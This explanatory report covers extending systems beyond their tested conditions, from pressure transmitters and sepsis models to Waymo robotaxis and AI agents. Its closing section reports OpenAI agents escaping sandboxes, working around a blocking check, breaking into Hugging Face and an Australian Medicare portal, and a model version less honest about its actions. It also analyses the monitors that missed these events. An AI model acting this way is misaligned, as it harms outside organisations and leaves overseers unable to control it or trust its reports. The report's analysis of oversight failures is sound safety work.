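If one of four transmitters drifts, its reading differs from the group average by three-quarters of the error. With two transmitters, each differs from the average by half the error, and engineers cannot tell which one has drifted. If all the transmitters drift together, the comparison shows no change. A plant at steady full power also keeps the pressure almost constant, so agreement at full power is weak evidence that the transmitters would agree at the very different pressure of an accident. Readings during start-up and shutdown cover more of the range.

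A transmitter can also give the right value but respond too slowly, for example because dirt has partly blocked the narrow tube that connects it to the process. Averages do not reveal this, so engineers analyse the small, rapid fluctuations in the signal, which become weaker or slower when the transmitter responds slowly.

The NRC took two decades to approve a form of in-service monitoring that plants would use. It approved the principle in 2000 with 14 conditions, but the industry found some of these too restrictive and expensive, according to the Department of Energy's *Optimization of Calibration Intervals of Nuclear Plant Pressure Transmitters* (2023) and an earlier department project summary. Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS), which developed the method now in use, applied for approval in July 2020. NRC staff audited the supporting documents and asked further questions, which AMS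 answered in its *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2021). The NRC approved the method in August 2021, but only to the extent set out in its safety evaluation, and each plant still needs a licence amendment. AMS, which sells the technology, has since reported approvals for six reactor units.

Technicians must still physically check any transmitter that monitoring has flagged, no later than the next refuelling shutdown. They also check the others after a fixed maximum interval, whatever the monitoring shows, because only an independent reference can reveal that a whole group has drifted together. If these checks find errors that monitoring missed, the longer interval is no longer justified.

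The plant extends only the time between checks on the transmitters. It does not run them at higher pressures, in a harsher environment or for a new purpose, and a mistake affects one instrument among several. The NRC could therefore let monitoring replace most of a routine test without having to accept it as evidence about untested conditions.

### The four regimes compared

| | What the owner extends | Evidence that replaces a test | Testing that remains | What ends or narrows permission |
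|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-engine airliners | Flying time from an airport on one engine | 250,000 engine-hours with few shutdowns, and fixes for their causes | A diversion flight with one engine off and other failures | Shutdowns with a common cause, or an unsafe condition in the aircraft type |
| Gas pipelines | Operation at a pressure without adequate test records, or with more people nearby | Inspection, repair and strength calculations | Digs and material tests; for a class change, a pressure test as a condition of entry | Serious defects without repair, or failure to meet the programme's conditions |
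| Reactor vessels | Years of operation | Samples that age faster than the wall | Breaking the samples; ultrasonic inspection of welds | A forecast above the temperature limit without an accepted remedy |
| Pressure transmitters | Time between calibrations | Comparison with other transmitters, and analysis of signal fluctuations | Physical checks of flagged transmitters, and of all others at a maximum interval | Excessive deviation, or errors that monitoring missed |

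In all four cases, the regulator still requires a physical test or check for something that routine operation would not reveal. Airliners rarely fly for hours on one engine, and a vessel wall shows no outward sign of becoming brittle. Similarly, service experience can support extending an aircraft's limit of validity but cannot replace test evidence. CS 470 does accept monitoring of a weak bridge, but only as an interim measure.

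The regulators also rely on more than one source of evidence about the thing they are approving. An airline can draw on data from the world fleet, a reactor operator on samples of its own vessel, and a plant engineer on three neighbouring transmitters. The owner of a single, unusual machine may have none of these and so have to do more of the testing.

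## Extending medical AI and automated vehicles to new conditions

The accuracy of software that reads scans or drives a car depends on how closely conditions resemble those in which its developers trained and tested it. The software can therefore operate outside its tested limits without physically deteriorating or being modified. This can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner or a robotaxi company starts service in another city.

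### Why a new hospital can be outside the validated range

Developers of medical AI usually train a program on the records of many past patients to find patterns that predict the diagnosis. Some of these patterns reflect the hospital rather than the disease. For example, staff often use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, so a program may learn to treat the look of a portable X-ray as a sign of serious illness. It would then raise too many alarms at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone. *Transforming sepsis management* lists differences in patients, medical practice and data quality as reasons such programs work less well in some hospitals than in others.

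A well-documented case is a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. A common measure of such models is AUROC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites.

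In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent check of the model on about 38,000 hospital stays, and measured only 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts on 18 per cent of stays. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled three studies with a combined cohort of more than 900,000 and found 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that independent results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83.

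The model's use of antibiotics as a predictor may have contributed, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a score that rises afterwards gives them no warning.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. For the comparison, they set each site's alert level so that the model would find 60 per cent of sepsis cases:

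| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to find 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning, for the cases it found | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, but an alert threshold that works at one hospital can fail at another. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would detect fewer than 60 per cent of Michigan's sepsis cases. Alerts also tend to be less reliable where sepsis is rarer. MetroHealth had false alarms on only 4 per cent of visits without sepsis, compared with 12 per cent in Oregon, but a smaller share of MetroHealth's alerts were correct because sepsis was about a third as common there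 as in Oregon.

The table also leaves out patients who developed sepsis within their first hour, before a blood count was available. They made up 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

The four systems kept the old model running in the background, without showing its alerts to staff, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. A hospital can also run a new model in the background before relying on it. The software scores real patients while doctors work as usual, and analysts later compare the scores with the diagnoses. Wong and colleagues recommend such local validation. Epic says that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

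### Monitoring inputs, outputs and accuracy

Once the software is in use, its inputs are the easiest thing to monitor. The hospital can record patients' ages, the make of scanner, the brightness of the images and the share of missing test results, and compare them with the original validation data. This form of usage monitoring can reveal on the first day that a third of the scans come from an untested make of scanner, but it can't show whether that affects the software's performance.

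A program's outputs are available just as quickly. If a program that used to flag 5 per cent of patients starts to flag 9 per cent, the cause could be a new scanner or a real outbreak. A steady rate is only weak evidence that the program is still accurate, because the total stays the same if it misses five more sick patients and wrongly flags five more healthy ones.

For medical AI, the equivalent of condition monitoring is checking accuracy, which requires knowing the true diagnosis. Confirming it may take hours or days for sepsis, but can take more than a year for a slow-growing cancer. Doctors also have to look for disease in patients whom the software cleared. If they order biopsies only for flagged patients, they will find the false alarms but few of the missed cases, and the software's *sensitivity*, the share of sick patients it flags, will look better than it is. A second reading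 of a random sample of cleared scans would reveal some of the missed cases.

Treatment can make the results harder to interpret. If an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection early, the patient may never meet the definition of sepsis, and the record will count a useful alert as a false one.

### How many patients it takes to notice a decline

Suppose validation showed a sensitivity of 90 per cent, and a hospital wants to know if it falls to 80 per cent. The hospital accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall. A standard approximation gives the number of confirmed cases it needs:

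$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

With $p_0 = 0.9$ and $p_1 = 0.8$, this comes to about 69. If 1 per cent of patients have the disease, the hospital has to examine about 6,900 people to find 69 cases. The program would miss about seven of them at 90 per cent sensitivity and about 14 at 80 per cent, so roughly seven extra patients go undiagnosed before the hospital has a good chance of noticing the drop in sensitivity.

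The same formula gives these results for other falls:

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Confirmed cases needed | Patients at 1% prevalence | Extra missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 252 | 25,200 | 13 |
| 80% | 69 | 6,900 | 7 |
| 70% | 20 | 2,000 | 4 |

A small decline can therefore harm more patients than a large one before anyone notices it.

Slow diagnosis adds to the harm. A clinic that screens 50 people a day needs about four and a half months to see 6,900. If doctors need another six months to confirm each diagnosis, the clinic will screen about 9,000 more people in the meantime, and the program will miss about nine more cases than it should. Screening takes even longer if performance falls only in a group that makes up a tenth of the clinic's patients, because the clinic has to screen 69,000 people to find 69 cases in that group.

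But the hospital may already have 69 confirmed cases in its archive, and it could run the software on them before any patient depends on the result. For diagnostic software, a new test can therefore be cheaper and safer than monitoring, whereas for an aircraft wing it costs far more. A hospital with a new type of scanner has no such archive, but it may be able to borrow cases from a hospital that bought the machine earlier.

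### Approving a change before it happens

If a program does badly on a new scanner, its maker may want to retrain it. In the US, a significant change to a medical device normally needs a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For AI this could mean an application for every important update.

A *predetermined change control plan* avoids this. The maker describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA authorises them along with the device. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) notes that this is particularly useful for devices meant to evolve over time. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2024), the plan should describe the changes, explain how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations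 for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The guidance covers all three main FDA review routes for devices, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains.

The maker still has to test each update. It commits in advance to the test data, performance measures and acceptance criteria. It may not use the plan to release an update that fails those criteria or to give the device a new medical purpose.

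Suppose a company sells software that finds bleeding in brain scans and wants to add a third make of scanner. Its plan might require 300 scans with confirmed bleeding from the new machine, and allow the update only if the lower 95 per cent confidence limit for sensitivity is above 85 per cent. If the software finds 270 of the 300, the lower limit is about 86 per cent and the company can release the update without a second review. If it finds 264, the limit is about 84 per cent and the company has to keep the old version or apply again. The company has to run the test in either case. A full plan would also set a limit on false alarms.

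Rules for monitoring after release are less developed. In September 2025 the FDA requested public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response, but the request imposed no new duties. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, providers, including the makers of many medical devices, will have to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Device makers can build this into the monitoring that EU medical device law already requires. The Act does not set a minimum number of confirmed cases, so a maker's monitoring programme could be too small to detect the decline in the example above.

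### Operational design domains

An automated vehicle's *operational design domain* is the equivalent of the validated range. It covers the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is approved to drive. Today's robotaxis are Level 4 vehicles. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) explains that a Level 4 vehicle drives without human intervention, but only within restricted areas or conditions, and must be able to bring itself to a safe stop if something fails.

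Some limits of the domain are easy to monitor. The vehicle can compare its position with a map of approved roads. Weather is harder, because the danger depends on several conditions at once. A car travelling at speed $v$ with reaction time $t$ and braking deceleration $a$ needs this distance to stop:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 90 metres to stop. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², it needs about 128 metres. If fog reduces its sensor range to 120 metres, the car can stop in time on the dry road but not on the wet one. A monitor with separate limits for fog and rain could miss this because the two effects combine, as running time and target speed did in the Patriot. Slowing to 25 metres per second would reduce the wet-road stopping distance to about 91 metres.

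When the monitor detects that the vehicle is leaving its domain, a fallback has to take over. The vehicle might slow down, leave at the next exit or stop on the shoulder. Stopping in a motorway lane can be dangerous, because in fog a stationary car may cause the crash that stopping was meant to avoid. The fallback operates in conditions that are too difficult for normal driving, so engineers have to test it beyond the limits of the domain. For example, a car that is allowed to drive only in light rain still needs a way to stop safely in heavy rain.

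### Runtime assurance

Aviation has a general form of this arrangement, called *runtime assurance*. An industry standard for it, ASTM F3269, first appeared in 2017 for drones, and a later edition extended it to aircraft systems in general. The standard deals with aircraft that have a complex function engineers cannot fully verify, such as a machine-learning controller. Engineers add a simpler monitor that compares the aircraft's state with a safety limit, and a backup controller that takes over before the aircraft crosses that limit. They can then apply the most rigorous verification to the monitor, the backup and the switch between controllers.

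The switch has to happen early enough for the backup to succeed. Suppose a drone must never fly below 50 metres and is descending at 10 metres per second. The monitor and switch take half a second, during which the drone drops 5 metres. The backup then slows the descent at 5 m/s², and the drone drops another 10 metres before it stops descending. With a 5-metre allowance for altimeter error, the monitor has to hand over control at 70 metres.

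If the owner fits a heavier load and the backup can manage only 2.5 m/s², the drone needs 20 metres to level off, and the handover has to happen at 80 metres. Handing over at the old trigger level would be too late, even if the monitor and backup both worked perfectly. An owner who changes the use therefore has to recheck the whole arrangement.

Runtime assurance works best when engineers can express the danger as a measurable limit and when a safe alternative exists. Keeping an aircraft above a minimum height meets both conditions. It is much harder to write a simple monitor that detects whether a bus ahead is letting children off. Such a monitor has to recognise the bus at least as reliably as the driving software does, and if it uses the same cameras and similar training data, both may make the same mistake.

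### How Waymo extends its service

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has been expanding quickly. In December 2025, CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reported that Waymo provided hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Phoenix and Atlanta, and planned to enter two dozen more cities.

Waymo began offering the public rides on motorways relatively late, in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its employees had been taking driverless rides on motorways around Phoenix since January 2024. Before that, the company had driven on motorways with specialists at the wheel. It added closed-course tests and simulation because dangerous events are too rare on motorways for ordinary driving to supply many examples. It has followed a similar order in new cities, starting with human drivers,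 then moving to supervised automated driving, employee rides and finally a public service.

Each source of evidence has different gaps. On a closed course, engineers can drop a load from a lorry in front of the car, but they can only test scenarios they have thought of. They can repeat the event in simulation thousands of times with small variations, but the results are useful only if the simulated sensors and tyres behave like real ones. Driving on public roads exposes the car to events nobody planned, although a supervisor's interventions can hide some of its mistakes. The existing fleet has driven far more miles than any test programme, but if it has never used motorways, its record provides no statistical bound on its failure rate there.

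Releasing the service to employees first limits the number of people at risk, but it does not protect other drivers on the same road.

### What fleet monitoring found: the school buses

All 50 American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses and then drove on while children could still be crossing.

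Waymo explained the problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted the movements of other road users. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the way and move on to clear the road. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release.

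The company's response took about eight weeks from the first known case:

- In mid-September, Waymo installed the new software widely.
- On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then passed it. Waymo found this event through fleet monitoring, but only later identified it as the first known case.
- In October, engineers looked into a rise in such events and found the cause.
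- On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to issue a correction outside the normal release schedule.
- Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed the correction on all affected cars.
- On 10 December, it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 police citations related to the fault and no collisions.

People outside Waymo also noticed the problem. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the regulator to open an investigation on 17 October. Cameras on school buses in Austin also filmed passing cars, so the school district could monitor Waymo's vehicles independently of the company.

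Tests could easily miss the fault. The feature for priority vehicles had worked before, and the trouble came from its interaction with a change elsewhere in the software. The fault also appeared in only some encounters. If it affected one in 1,000, a test with 300 bus encounters would have a 26 per cent chance of revealing it. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that the company's cars met thousands of school buses a week (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). With 3,000 encounters a week, the fleet would produce about three cases a week. Fleet monitoring can therefore find rare faults quickly, but here each case meant driving past a bus that was loading or unloading children.

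### After the correction

The violations continued after November. By January 2026, CBS News had reported at least four in Austin since the update. The district says Waymo refused its request to suspend service during school bus hours. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported similar requests in Austin and Atlanta.

One later case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, according to the NTSB, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car had correctly stopped and requested help. The error was the assistant's, so correcting the way the car predicts traffic could not have prevented it. Remote assistance needs its own detection tests,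 in which assistants answer questions under realistic time pressure about buses whose signal status is known.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus, which supports Waymo's point that human drivers often break this law too. Peña said the company was confident that its cars performed better than people around school buses, and cited more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison would need to account for how often each group encountered school buses.

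On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is encouraging, but schools close in summer, and citations count only violations that someone records and reports.

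Waymo handled a later fault differently. In some conditions, its cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA, the company tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while engineers worked on a permanent remedy, and every affected car had these changes by 20 April 2026. Waymo reduced the operational design domain until it could show that the software was safe in the excluded conditions.

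A pause during school-run hours would have done the same for the buses. Waymo would have lost some rides and inconvenienced passengers, but the pause would not have depended on diagnosing the fault correctly. It would also have protected children from the remote assistant's error, which the software correction did not address. Before expanding, an operator could agree on such a restriction, to take effect once violations reach a fixed number.

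### The UN rules and in-service reporting

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, the first of their kind according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to validate their systems through simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and show that the systems perform at least as well as a competent human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) explains that manufacturers must also present a safety case, and monitor and report on performance after the vehicles enter service.

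The forum adopted the same technical rules under two international agreements, and the Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains how the agreements differ. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks. The US, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. By voting for the rules, they committed to considering them through their own legal processes, but the vote does not itself change national law.

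WAM expected the rules to take effect within about a month of the vote, while the secretary of the working group behind them told AFP he expected January 2027. January fits better with the 1958 agreement, which gives countries six months to object to a new regulation.

The new rules depend heavily on evidence from operation. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the draft set no single performance threshold. This makes sense because a fixed list of tests would cover only a small part of what a car meets on the road, and manufacturers could tune their software to pass it. But without fixed criteria, two authorities could reach different decisions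 on the same safety case, and the quality of the monitoring becomes more important.

Manufacturers will have to report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. How useful these reports are depends on how authorities define such occurrences. If only crashes count, none of the 12 citations in Waymo's recall would be reported, although they revealed a fault that could have killed a child. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed more measurable criteria for classifying occurrences in October 2026.

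The Commission also wants manufacturers to have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. A faulty software release can reach thousands of cars within days, whereas a metal part usually cracks in one aircraft before the others. Waymo needed 12 days to install its school-bus correction on all its cars. Under the plan, an operator could restore the previous software or restrict the service while engineers look for the cause. The working group expects at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

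## AI agents used beyond the tasks they were evaluated on

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account to carry out a task over many steps. Its developer evaluates it on a set of tasks before release, then monitors it as customers give it longer tasks, more tools and access to systems that the evaluation did not include. The limits of what the developer has tested are hard to state, whereas a robotaxi company can draw its approved roads on a map.

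### What an agent evaluation covers

One widely used measure comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and times them. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

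$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The *time horizon* $h$ is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. It measures task difficulty, not the agent's running time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

METR estimates how long a task must take a person before an AI agent's success rate on it falls to half. In May 2026 it added a notice that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. If an agent completes most of the longest tasks, the results can't show where its success rate would fall to half.

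A success rate of 50 per cent is also far below what most owners need. With a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours and a $\beta$ of 1, an agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time on four-hour tasks, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Success rates also vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

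Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have clear instructions, need little background knowledge, and produce results that a computer can score. Much real work lacks these features. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the agent must operate a computer by looking at the screen. At that ratio, a 16-hour horizon for software would fall to about 10 to 24 minutes. Task length may even be the wrong measure for some work. OpenAI found that the price of a job in one programming benchmark did not predict whether a model would succeed at it, although price should roughly reflect the hours involved.

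The time horizon measures only ability. An owner who wants to extend an agent's use also needs to know whether it will do something harmful, and short safety tests can miss this. Suppose an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of taking a seriously unwanted action in each hour of work. A one-hour test would reveal the problem in one run out of 1,000, but the chance of at least one such action over a 100-hour task is about 9.5 per cent. If the hourly chance also rises as the agent keeps working, short tests are even more misleading, as short runs of the Patriot were.

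### A long-running model inside OpenAI

OpenAI encountered this problem in 2026 with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited internal group access to the model and monitored its actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed.

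In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. It had been told to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging system, but it followed the contest rules, which asked entrants to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the isolated environment meant to keep it away from outside systems, and then published the result. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, so a half-hour test would not have revealed a problem with either this model or the earlier ones.

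In the other, the model tried to retrieve private solutions that other systems had submitted for the same problem. An automatic check blocked the attempt, but the model worked around the check. OpenAI's controls mostly checked one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable even though the sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused internal use and made four changes:

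- It turned the failures into new evaluations, designed to resemble the length and conditions of real use.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, which its models had been worse at.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user.
- It gave users a better view of what the model had done.

OpenAI therefore added new tests as well as monitoring. Before restoring limited access, it tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity.

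This resembles testing an inspection method on parts with known cracks, but the published result is much less informative. OpenAI does not give the number of replays, the share of actions caught or the number of false alarms, so outsiders cannot estimate a detection probability or compare it with aviation's standard of finding 29 out of 29 cracks. The model may not have misbehaved the same way each time, which makes the results harder to interpret. The test also used failures that OpenAI already knew about when it designed the safeguards, so it is weak evidence that they would catch new kinds of failure.

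The severity ratings are also debatable. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to end every process it had permission to end. The command had no effect only because it timed out, which is a poor reason to treat the action as minor.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026 and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since access had returned several weeks earlier. On the same day, its staff found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into another company's systems. The two findings are compatible because those agents were running in evaluations that the new safeguards did not cover.

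### The Hugging Face intrusion: warning time and detection delay

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Agents escaped the isolated test environment and searched the internet for solutions to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

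Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems prompted an investigation. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident.

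The report gives times for the main events, which make it possible to compare the warning time with the detection delay. The agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July and first extracted internal data from Hugging Face early on 11 July, about three days later. OpenAI's alert came more than 11 days after they had reached the internet. But there had been earlier signs:

| Date | What staff or monitors noticed | What OpenAI did | Time relative to the first breach on 11 July |
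|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of incident response were still unaware of the significance of the messages in early July | 46 days before |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced the activity to an evaluation and let it continue | 14 days before |
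| 5 July | An outage led staff to discover that agents had taken control of a shared service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the known routes and resumed evaluations on 7 July | 6 days before |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and found the link to Hugging Face the next day | 8 days after |

OpenAI had enough warning time but responded inadequately. On 27 June the alert worked and staff identified the right evaluation, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. The 2009 helicopter crash followed a similar unheeded warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

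METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed the incident independently. But OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the earlier alerts therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

OpenAI has since set response times in advance. It aims for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff therefore now need a reason to let an activity continue, whereas on 27 June they had looked for a reason to stop the evaluation.

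OpenAI also claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, which would leave ample time for a response that takes about an hour. But OpenAI already knew the details of the incident when it made this claim, and it acknowledges that hindsight helped it recognise this kind of behaviour. In another retrospective check, an automatic reviewer that OpenAI offers to customers flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. A monitor does not have to catch every action if it catches one early and staff then stop the run. OpenAI's report gives no false-alarm rate for either system.

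An hour can also be too long. On 11 July, agents shared working credentials with each other only 26 minutes after the first confirmed leak of internal data from Hugging Face. If the leak had been the first sign, staff could have met both 30-minute targets and still responded too late.

### The Australian portal: 83 days until notification

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed earlier training and evaluation runs to look for other affected organisations. In mid-August it identified activity involving four Australian government bodies, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The most serious case concerned a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

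Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from documents released in the Australian parliament. Between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time (still 18 June in the US), an agent researching medical spending found a way into the portal and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented this by 12 August, 54 days later. It waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency in charge, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff there did not see the message for almost 36 hours, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

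OpenAI found this incident by searching the records of what it described as billions of runs, not through an alert. The Australian government had not noticed the access either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Reviewing old records can show how often an agent has misbehaved, but a review weeks later cannot prevent an incident that lasts about an hour.

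The description of the event changed. OpenAI said in its email of 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the later public statement, as reported by IT-Online, lists credentials among the items the model retrieved. OpenAI maintains that it has found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the access and for its handling of the response.

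### How an agent differs from a cracking structure

A crack usually has to grow before it causes harm, but an agent can delete a database or publish a secret in one action. Reversing the action may not undo its effects. OpenAI quickly closed the public contest entry that its long-running model had posted, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. That did no great damage, but a leaked password or patient file would be just as hard to take back.

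There is also no law, like those for metal fatigue, for predicting what an agent will do next from its past behaviour. OpenAI did find some patterns in the evaluations behind the Hugging Face intrusion. Agents became more likely to join the unauthorised message exchange when tasks were harder and when they had more room to reason. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

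Impossible tasks may thus be to an agent what severe loading is to an aircraft. A customer whose files are often missing or whose tools often fail may expose an agent to much harsher conditions than the test did. But this result comes from one evaluation, and customers often can't tell in advance which tasks are impossible. The result is a good reason to include impossible tasks in a test, but it doesn't provide a measure comparable to equivalent flight hours.

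An AI agent changes more often than an aircraft does. Sometimes only the setup around the model changes, such as its standing instructions or the software that connects it to tools. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the model's tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the setup that ordinary customers use. This is reassuring for those customers, but a company that builds its own setup cannot assume the same protection.

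A new version can also be worse than the old one. OpenAI planned to follow its GPT-6 Astra model with GPT-6.1 Astra, but cancelled the release in September 2026 after internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the new model was less honest about which actions it had taken, went ahead without asking permission, and at times used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI found these problems by testing the new version, and could not have found them from GPT-6 Astra's record in use.

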